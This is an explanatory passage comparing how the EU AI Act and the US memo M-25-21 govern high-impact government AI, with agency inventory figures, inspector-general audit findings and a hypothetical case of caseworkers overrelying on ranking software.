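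This comparison is a strength. If caseworkers without software would find only 600 of the 1,000 neediest households, then software that finds 700 helps another 100. The three European articles don't require a developer to make this comparison. However, M-25-21 doesn't set a minimum score either. It requires a plan to stop using AI not performing "at an appropriate level", and the agency decides what that level is.

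An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must review each waiver every year, report it to OMB and publish a summary. Small, temporary pilots are exempt, although agencies should still follow the practices where practicable. Agencies had to stop using non-compliant high-impact AI by 3 April 2026 unless a waiver or the pilot exemption applied.

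The words "principal basis" give agencies more discretion than the European rules do. Under M-25-21, AI can be high-impact even with human oversight, but an agency could argue that its caseworkers rely mainly on their own reading of each application. If its officials accept this argument, none of the seven practices is compulsory. Under the AI Act, the company would still have to comply because the software profiles people.

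Agencies and their auditors already disagree about which uses of AI are high-impact. The Small Business Administration ran a pilot with the software company Palantir to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Managers maintained that the pilot was not high-impact, but the agency's inspector general thought it was, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*. M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening among its 15 categories, but the federal personnel agency has advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

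### What agencies did by the deadline

Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventories, 445 of them high-impact. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, compiled from government data by the website AI Analytics, counts how many of the 445 high-impact uses had each safeguard.

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | No information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
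| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

These figures make the situation look worse than it was. An agency may have acted even where it left a blank, and many of the systems were not yet in use. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the 445 systems but had deployed only about 90, and it later published information about the safeguards on the deployed ones.

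FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 agencies had done by April 2026. The Department of Labor reported it had paused or ended every noncompliant use. NASA claimed its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had finished the independent review. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact. The reclassification may well be correct for an office assistant, but it also removed the duty to comply. FedScoop found very few waivers, perhaps because reclassifying a system takes less effort than justifying a waiver.

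The Department of Homeland Security updated its AI inventory three months late. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, the department relabelled a licence plate tool as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2025, and deleted the entries about the tool's safeguards. It also downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason. However, it retired software that scored immigrants on how likely they were to abscond, and upgraded an airport screening tool to high-impact.

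Auditors found similar gaps in other agencies. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) examined eight of the Agriculture Department's AI uses and found that officials had not performed or documented the required reviews of whether those uses were high-impact. It also found that 73 of the department's 82 operational AI uses had started without the required security authorisation.

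Auditors examined five high-impact systems that help the IRS select its work. Two had no impact assessment, and four had no record of data-quality tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*. IRS staff told the auditors they had checked the data, but the database behind all five systems carries a notice advising users not to rely on it in place of the original records for operational decisions. The IRS agreed to complete the assessments by November 2026, seven months after M-25-21's deadline for agencies to stop using noncompliant systems.

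These audits are mostly about missing documents, so they don't show how often the systems make mistakes. But an agency with no test records can't show an auditor whether its system is accurate.

### When controls fail after approval

The two sets of rules put their questions in a different order and ask different people for evidence.

| | EU AI Act | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of questions | Is the use banned? Is its purpose high-risk? Does the system meet all the duties? | Is the output a principal basis for an important decision? Is there an exemption? Has the agency followed the practices? |
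| Main evidence | Developer's tests against thresholds it set in advance | Agency's tests and a comparison with its existing process |
| Who approves | Usually the developer | An agency official |
| If the system stops complying | Developer must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it | Agency must stop using it |

The remedies written into European law are stronger. A city that has reason to think its software presents a risk must suspend it and tell the developer and the authorities. Regulators can order a system off the market and act against a dangerous one even if it meets every requirement. Applicants can complain to a regulator and ask for an explanation of a decision. But the high-risk duties don't apply yet, so nobody knows how often authorities will use these powers.

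The American duty to stop is simpler and already in force, but each agency largely enforces it on itself. Inspectors general can expose a failure and recommend changes, as they did at the IRS, but they cannot switch a system off. M-25-21 also gives members of the public no rights, so a rejected applicant would have to rely on other laws or the agency's appeals process.

Some failures would be hard to detect under either set of rules. Suppose the housing caseworkers gradually stop checking and accept the software's top 1,000. The number of needy households that receive help falls from 850 to 700, although the software is as accurate as before. Both sets of rules require monitoring, but neither requires the city to measure how many of the software's errors its caseworkers catch, which is the proof Green wanted. A supervisor might notice that the caseworkers rarely change the software's ranking.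 To find out how many needy households they were missing, the city would have to pay someone to reread a sample of the rejected applications.
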